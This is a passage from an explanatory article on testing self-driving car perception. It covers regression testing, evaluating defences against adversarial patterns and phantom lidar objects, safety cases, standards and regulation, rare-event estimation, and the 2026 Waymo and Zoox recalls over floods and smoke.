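The developer then looks for the cause by changing one thing at a time. They remove the fog with an image editor, then darken the lorry, then move the cyclist. If the detector finds the cyclist as soon as the lorry is dark, the problem is contrast, and adding images of cyclists in fog on empty roads would not address it. The label needs checking too, because annotators may have overlooked the same cyclist in similar training images.

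Then the developer collects variants from recordings, edited images or a simulator, with different cyclists, pale vehicles, distances and fog densities. Some go into the training data and the rest are kept for testing. Each scene has to go entirely into one set or the other, because two frames a tenth of a second apart are almost the same picture. Networks can memorise their training images. One of Ford and colleagues' networks, trained on noisy images, got 99.9 per cent of its training images right but only 77.5 per cent of new images with the same noise.

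Held-out variants should also differ in ways the developer did not plan. Another classifier, also trained with noise, recognised 57 per cent of very noisy images when the software added the noise in memory. It recognised only 10 per cent when the same kind of images came from compressed files, although people can hardly see the difference. A developer who tested only the first version would have reported a successful repair. By the 3/r rule, the detector must pass about 300 independent variants without a miss to support a claim that its failure rate is below 1 per cent.

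After retraining, developers also have to check that the new version still passes the old cases, which is called regression testing. The total number of failures can hide new ones. If the old version failed 100 of 1,000 stored cases and the new one fails 80, it may have fixed 50 and broken 30 that used to work, and one of those 30 may involve a child on a crossing. Developers therefore have to look at each case that changed from pass to fail.

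*Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows why such a check should include results by class. It adapted lidar detectors to six kinds of corruption, and average precision for cars on corrupted KITTI data rose from 61.0 to 64.4 for one detector and from 62.2 to 67.1 for another. Results improved in eleven of the twelve combinations of dataset, detector and class. The exception was pedestrians on the ONCE dataset, where one detector fell from 4.19 to 3.87. The drop is small, and a developer should be more concerned that the detector was already missing nearly every pedestrian before adaptation.

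### When a test set wears out

A score loses its meaning if developers use the same test to choose among many versions. Take 20 versions that all have a true recall of 90 per cent, and a test with 400 independent cases. Chance alone gives each score a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 1.5 percentage points.

The best of 20 independent scores averages about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the best version will score about 92.8 per cent, then fall back to 90 on new cases. This inflation is smaller when versions resemble one another, as real ones do. But developers also look at the failed cases and collect similar training data, which makes the inflation larger and much harder to calculate.

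A common precaution is to keep two sets of test cases. Developers use one every day. A separate team runs the other only before a release and gives the developers a score without showing them the individual cases. Once the developers have seen those cases, they can add them to the regression tests to check whether an old fault has returned, but new recordings have to replace them in the release test.

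### Testing a defence against an informed attacker

Fresh cases are enough to test a repair for fog, but not a defence against attacks, because an attacker can study the defence and compute a new pattern for it. Lyu and colleagues' retrained detector recovered almost completely against the camouflage it had trained on, but this result doesn't show how it would perform against camouflage computed for the retrained version. Chen and colleagues likewise tested their retrained models on altered images that they had apparently generated for the original models.

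Some defences only make harmful patterns harder to find. Rounding pixel values, for example, can leave a search without a usable gradient, so it finds nothing even though the errors are still there. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences of this kind that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and found that none improved accuracy in random noise. Testing in noise is therefore an easy first check. A defence that fails it is suspect, but passing proves little, since a model whose only defence is training with noise would also pass.

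A test of a defence has to include attacks designed with that defence in mind, as well as images that haven't been attacked. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, randomly changing the image reduced the distance error at close range from 34.45 to 5.04 metres, but the attack took no account of these changes. An attacker who knows what kinds of random change to expect can choose a pattern for its average effect over all of them, just as designers of physical patterns average over distances and angles. The defence also caused errors when there was only mild noise in the image. For cars 60 to 80 metres away, the system underestimated the distance by 24 metres on average, enough to make a car brake for no reason.

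*AdROD* uses a detector that draws random numbers while it runs. The simulated attacker knows the whole defence and the distribution of those numbers, but not the numbers themselves. This is a reasonable rule for testing defences. Hiding the design from the attacker would make the results look better, but a manufacturer can't rely on secrecy for software it installs in thousands of cars.

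## How test findings enter safety arguments, regulation and recalls

After repairing and retesting a detector, a developer still has to decide whether the car is ready for public roads and, in many countries, convince an authority that it is. Test results alone can't settle this, because someone has to explain why they are relevant and sufficient. The explanation usually goes in a safety case, which *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to enter the market.

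A safety case begins with a main claim, for example that the car does not put pedestrians at unreasonable risk within its operational design domain. The developer divides this into smaller claims, such as that perception detects pedestrians early enough and that the planner leaves them enough room, and keeps dividing until each claim is narrow enough to test. If a detector finds all 1,000 pedestrians in a daylight test, the result supports a claim about daylight, but a claim about night driving needs its own evidence. The developer also has to state the assumptions behind the case, such as how quickly the brakes respond.

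People who write a safety argument usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. Testers who search for corner cases and construct adversarial examples can counter this tendency because they are trying to prove a claim false.

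### What four standards cover

ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers harm that occurs even when nothing is broken. For example, a detector can miss a pedestrian in costume while the camera and the computer both work as designed. The standard divides scenarios into four groups by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous.

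Corner-case search mainly targets the unknown hazardous scenarios. Suppose nobody at a company knows that its detector misses cyclists beside white lorries in fog. When a tester finds the failure, the scenario becomes known but remains hazardous until retraining fixes the failure or the company stops driving in fog. A search also finds strange scenes that the car handles well, which then count as known and harmless. The developer has to argue that little risk remains from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Tests can measure the risk from the known ones, but the developer has to estimate the risk from the unknown ones.

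ISO 21448 excludes security threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers. Under that standard, developers list what an attacker could interfere with, then rate how much harm an attack would cause and how feasible it is, for example by the time, expertise and equipment it needs. They then decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. Because they rate feasibility, they don't have to estimate how often attacks happen.

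ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds requirements for machine learning in road vehicles, including how developers specify training data, look for gaps in it and show that a model performs well enough. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the whole safety case. It lists many topics for developers to consider, requires independent assessment, and has developers keep checking after release whether their claims still hold.

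| Standard | Main question | Deliberately altered sign or false lidar object |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Can the system cause harm without a fault? | Only accidental equivalents, such as dirt, ordinary graffiti or reflections |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Who could attack the vehicle, how easily and with what result? | The best fit for both, but clearer for lidar than for a sign |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Are the data and the model good enough? | The model's robustness, but not the attacker's abilities |
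| UL 4600 | Is the safety case complete and convincing? | Both belong in the case, but the developer chooses the method |

The altered sign is harder to fit under ISO/SAE 21434 than false laser light because the standard protects the vehicle's electronics, and the sign is part of the road. Laser light interferes directly with a component, while an altered sign leaves the car untouched and the camera records it correctly. A developer could also assign the test to the wrong team, since the safety team may regard stickers that hide a stop sign from the detector as an attack, and the security team may regard them as a weakness in perception. The safety case should therefore name one team as responsible for the test, whatever the intention behind the stickers.

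### A phantom vehicle from test to claim

Suppose a developer repeats the ATLAS injection test and its detector reports the phantom vehicle in 32 per cent of cases, as CenterPoint did. The table shows how this finding would be used in the safety case and which judgements the test can't settle.

| Stage | What the developer has | Judgement beyond the test |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | The detector reports 32 per cent of simulated phantoms | Could real equipment produce these points on a moving car? |
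| Hazard analysis | Hard braking for a phantom can cause a rear-end collision | How likely is an attempt, and how closely do other drivers follow? |
| Design change | Gentle braking until the camera confirms the vehicle | Do fewer false emergency stops justify later braking for real vehicles? |
| Regression test | No failures with 300 new phantoms and 300 real vehicles | Do these cases resemble a dark night or an informed attacker's next attempt? |
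| Remaining-risk claim | An upper limit on the failure rate under stated conditions | Is the limit low enough, and who decides? |

For the hazard analysis, suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 25 metres per second, with another car 30 metres behind at the same speed. The self-driving car brakes at 7 metres per second squared for an obstacle that isn't there. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard. That driver needs 25 × 1.5 = 37.5 metres more than the first car to stop, which is longer than the 30-metre gap, so the cars collide. If the self-driving car brakes at only 3 metres per second squared and the driver behind still brakes at 7, the gap shrinks by only about 6 metres before their speeds match, and the cars don't collide.

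The developer therefore limits braking to 3 metres per second squared for any vehicle that only the lidar detects, but this also lengthens the stopping distance for real obstacles. If a lorry is stopped in the lane and the camera takes half a second to confirm it, the stopping distance rises from about 45 to 52 metres. If the camera never confirms it, as might happen with a dark lorry at night, the car needs 104 metres. The test with phantoms measures only the rule's benefit, so the regression test also needs real vehicles in poor light.

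By the 3/r rule, a developer whose software passes tests with 300 independent phantoms without a failure can defend the claim that, in dry daylight on motorways, this version brakes hard for fewer than 1 per cent of phantoms of the tested kinds. Claiming that the car is safe from lidar attacks would go far beyond the evidence, because that would include equipment, weather and attackers that nobody tested.

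### Estimating what nobody has seen

For unknown scenarios, a log of unusual events provides a rough estimate. Suppose a fleet has logged N = 2,000 such events and engineers have sorted them into kinds. Of these events, n₁ = 40 are the only example of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives the probability that the next event will be of a new kind:

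P(new kind) ≈ n₁ / N = 40 / 2,000 = 2 per cent.

We can see why by shuffling the 2,000 events and picking the last one. The chance that its kind is absent from the other 1,999 is 40 in 2,000, because only 40 events are the single example of their kind. The next event on the road is in almost the same position as that last event, so it has about the same chance of being a new kind.

The estimate has a margin of error. If n₂ is the number of kinds with exactly two examples, the standard error is roughly

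√(n₁ + 2n₂ − n₁²/N) / N.

With n₂ = 20, this is √79.2 / 2,000, or 0.45 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval is about 1.1 to 2.9 per cent.

If the fleet logs an unusual event every 500 miles, it encounters a new kind about once every 25,000 miles. Most new kinds may be harmless. If the car mishandles one in 20, it mishandles a new kind of event about once every 500,000 miles. Developers can't measure that share directly from the log, because it contains no examples of kinds the fleet hasn't encountered yet. They can estimate it by checking how the car handled the first example of each known kind, before anyone retrained the software on it.

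The 2 per cent estimate depends heavily on how the engineers sort the events. If they classify animals on the road by species, the number of single examples might rise from 40 to 200 and the estimate to 10 per cent. If they put all animals in one class, the number might fall to 10 and the estimate to 0.5 per cent, though the road is equally dangerous in each case. A developer could get a low estimate by choosing broad classes, so the classes should be fixed before the count and based on the response the car needs. A deer and a loose horse can share a class because the car should brake for both, but a wet road and a flooded one need separate classes because they call for different responses.

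The estimate also assumes that the next event comes from the same conditions as the log, which stops being true when the fleet enters a new city or its first winter. Events must also be roughly independent. If one storm floods 30 streets, counting them as 30 events makes the log look more complete than it is. The log may also lack kinds of objects that perception confidently overlooks.

A developer needs a reason to expect that the car will respond safely to an unfamiliar scene. The car might treat any solid object in its path as an obstacle, whatever its class, and slow down whenever its sensors' range is shorter than usual. Testers can check such rules with objects they kept out of the training data. But the rules don't help with a hazard that the sensors fail to detect.

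### The law in late 2026

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two texts on automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous systems. Their legal effects differ. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft regulation on 30 July. It becomes law unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

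The other text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is part of a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. It doesn't bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) says that each member country is expected to begin that process but can decline by giving written reasons.

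Connected Automated Driving, a European information site, describes the safety level in the global text as that of a competent and careful human driver, with no unreasonable risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, present a safety case for the entire driving task, and monitor their vehicles after release. UN News adds that simulation tools must meet credibility criteria.

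According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted both texts explained that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This approach suits corner cases, since a manufacturer could train its software to pass any fixed list of them. But it also depends heavily on the assessor's judgement, so two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

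The main EU text is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. Its performance requirements address ordinary traffic, critical situations that call for emergency manoeuvres, the limits of the operational design domain, and technical failures. Because these systems are so complex, the regulation does not rely on tests alone. Manufacturers must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime. The regulation permits simulation if the manufacturer shows that its tools are credible.

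EU approval of whole vehicles with automated driving systems began under a small-series scheme, which limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 24 March 2026 lifts the limit for automated valet parking. Starting with valet parking is cautious, because a car that parks itself in a garage meets far fewer corner cases than a robotaxi.

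Attacks fall mainly under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), on cyber security, which the EU requires for new cars. Manufacturers must assess every threat in its annex "as well as any other relevant risk", and the authority must refuse approval if they don't. The annex includes interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for which it gives the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. It doesn't mention altered road signs or false lidar objects.

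The false lidar object fits the regulation's entry on sensor interference. It is less certain that the regulation covers the altered sign, because it defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". An authority could still require the manufacturer to assess the sign as another relevant risk. The countermeasure listed for sensor interference, security controls on systems with remote access, would do nothing against a laser pointed at a lidar, but where a listed measure isn't suitable, the manufacturer has to find one that is. For manipulated data, UNECE also suggests comparing different sources of information, which is the same principle as checking lidar against a camera.

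The United States has no performance standard for self-driving perception. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the federal safety standards, and NHTSA intervenes when it finds a defect. In *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025), the agency asked for views on research into how vehicles with unusual designs can comply with 81 existing standards. That research would not by itself create a test of whether a car detects a pedestrian in fog. TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that NHTSA aims to complete broader competency standards for autonomous vehicles before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

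| Rules | Rare scenarios | Simulation | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Safety case for the entire driving task, monitoring after release | One of three required kinds of testing, with credible tools | Reporting guidance in preparation |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 (in force) | Critical situations, limits of the design domain, failures | Permitted with credible tools | Section on cyber security |
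| UN Regulation No. 155 (in force) | Outside its scope | No specific rule | Assessment of listed threats and any other relevant risk |
| US federal standards | No specific test of perception | No specific rule | No binding standard for attacks on perception |

### A flooded road and a burning building

Recalls show which hazards remained after a company tested and released its cars. In May 2026 Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles. According to its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. It detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that a Waymo car ended up in a creek in San Antonio, and this appears to be the same car.

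By that account the failure lay in planning. The car would have passed a component-level test that checked only whether the software detected the water, but failed a closed-loop test that required it to stop before the water's edge. Perception still played a part, because a camera or lidar measures the surface of the water and not the road underneath, so the planner had to act without knowing the depth. A car that stopped at every puddle would be useless, so a tester has to decide in advance how much uncertainty about the depth should make the car stop.

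Waymo's first remedy, on the day of the incident, was to restrict driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather controls and map changes. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall. NHTSA replied that Waymo would have to describe that remedy in an amended report.

The restriction didn't prevent a similar incident a month later, on 20 May, when another empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. The company halted service in five cities. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the flooding had begun before the weather service sent out a flash flood advisory. The company used such alerts as one of several inputs, but it did not answer a question about flooding without bad weather, for example from a burst water main. A passenger in a different Waymo told the newspaper that her car had driven into a flooded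 road at normal speed. If she is right, that car may not have detected the water, which would be a perception failure. Establishing this would take more than one passenger's impression, such as the car's own recording.

Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, recalled its 105 robotaxis in July 2026. On 20 June, an empty car had driven into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not marked with traffic cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator guided it back out, and the emergency crew then set out cones. The amended filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", so the failure began in perception.

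Zoox first strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from fires, then released new software on 15 July, 25 days after the incident. The update improved the cars' existing ability to detect smoke. The company did not disclose whether it had retrained a model, added a rule or both, so outsiders can't tell whether it would also work for steam or dust.

The table also lists two other Waymo recalls. The first, from 2025, concerned the priority the software gave to keeping out of other vehicles' way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* records 12 traffic citations but no collisions in that case. The second, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), concerned motorway construction zones.

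| Recall | Perception | Planning | First measure | Further remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, wrong priority (2025) | No failure stated | Gave too much priority to not blocking other vehicles | Software update | None needed |
| Waymo, flooded roads (May 2026) | Detected potentially impassable water | Slowed but did not stop | Operating restriction and map changes | In development at the time of filing |
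| Waymo, construction zones (June 2026) | Sometimes failed to recognise the zone | Sometimes put avoiding other hazards first | Restriction on motorway driving | Software to detect and avoid the zones |
| Zoox, smoke (July 2026) | May not detect heavy smoke | Drove in, then braked hard | Measures to keep away from fires | Software update |

None of the companies describes its remedy as retraining, though a "software update" could include it. In all three recalls of 2026, the company restricted operations first, probably because it needs only hours to limit where its cars drive, while new software needs the regression tests that retraining requires.

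These hazards were already familiar. Flooded roads have long appeared in discussions of corner cases, and emergency crews deal with smoke every day. If the log already contained floods and smoke, a Good-Turing estimate would not have revealed either problem, because it measures how often new kinds of scene appear, not how well the car handles the kinds already seen. The recalls therefore suggest that a test's expected responses and pass criteria deserve as much attention as the search for stranger scenes.

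They also can't show how common such failures are. Zoox found only one such event in its records. At 95 per cent confidence, a single event is compatible with a true average of between 0.03 and 5.6 events over the same amount of driving.

### Recalls and crash rates

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about 182 crashes in all, compared with about 1,023 expected at its human benchmark rate. The difference is the 841 crashes that the company says it has avoided. The recalls don't contradict this, because human drivers also drive into floodwater, and some drown, but their errors don't lead to recalls.

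However, the average doesn't show that a rare hazard is under control. If the flood defect had caused ten more injury crashes, Waymo's injury crash rate would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.71. The comparison with human drivers also depends on where and when the cars drive. When Waymo suspends service during a storm and human drivers keep going, its cars avoid some of the most dangerous miles. This benefits its passengers but doesn't show that the software would drive those miles safely. A fair benchmark would compare Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same places, at the same times and in the same weather.

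Crash rates also leave out some harm. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may not hit anything, but the delay could lead to a death. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that NHTSA's head warned in July 2026 of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers. Measuring this harm requires counting delays and obstructions as well as crashes.

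### Attacks in public service

None of these four filings attributes a failure to an attack, and there appears to be no publicly documented case of someone using an adversarial pattern or false lidar points against a self-driving car in public service. In the nearest well-known example, which involved no computation, activists in San Francisco stopped Cruise and Waymo robotaxis in 2023 by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cones were real objects, so the cars had some reason to stop, but the protest showed that strangers will interfere with robotaxis when it is cheap and easy.

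The lack of documented attacks is only modest evidence that attacks don't happen. An attack that makes a car brake briefly for a phantom object may cause no crash to report, and an engineer who reviews the recording might blame an ordinary sensor fault. UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to report new cyber attacks to the approval authority at least once a year, but it doesn't require anyone to publish those reports.

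Reporting rules may also overlook attacks that leave the car's electronics untouched. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to make manufacturers report any cyber security threat to a safety-critical electronic control unit, one of the car's built-in computers. The earlier wording covered only units that an attacker had already compromised. The change would cover more cases, but a sticker on a stop sign does not compromise a control unit, so a manufacturer could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. To detect such an attack, someone would have to keep the original sensor data from unexplained braking and missed signs, then go back and photograph the sign.
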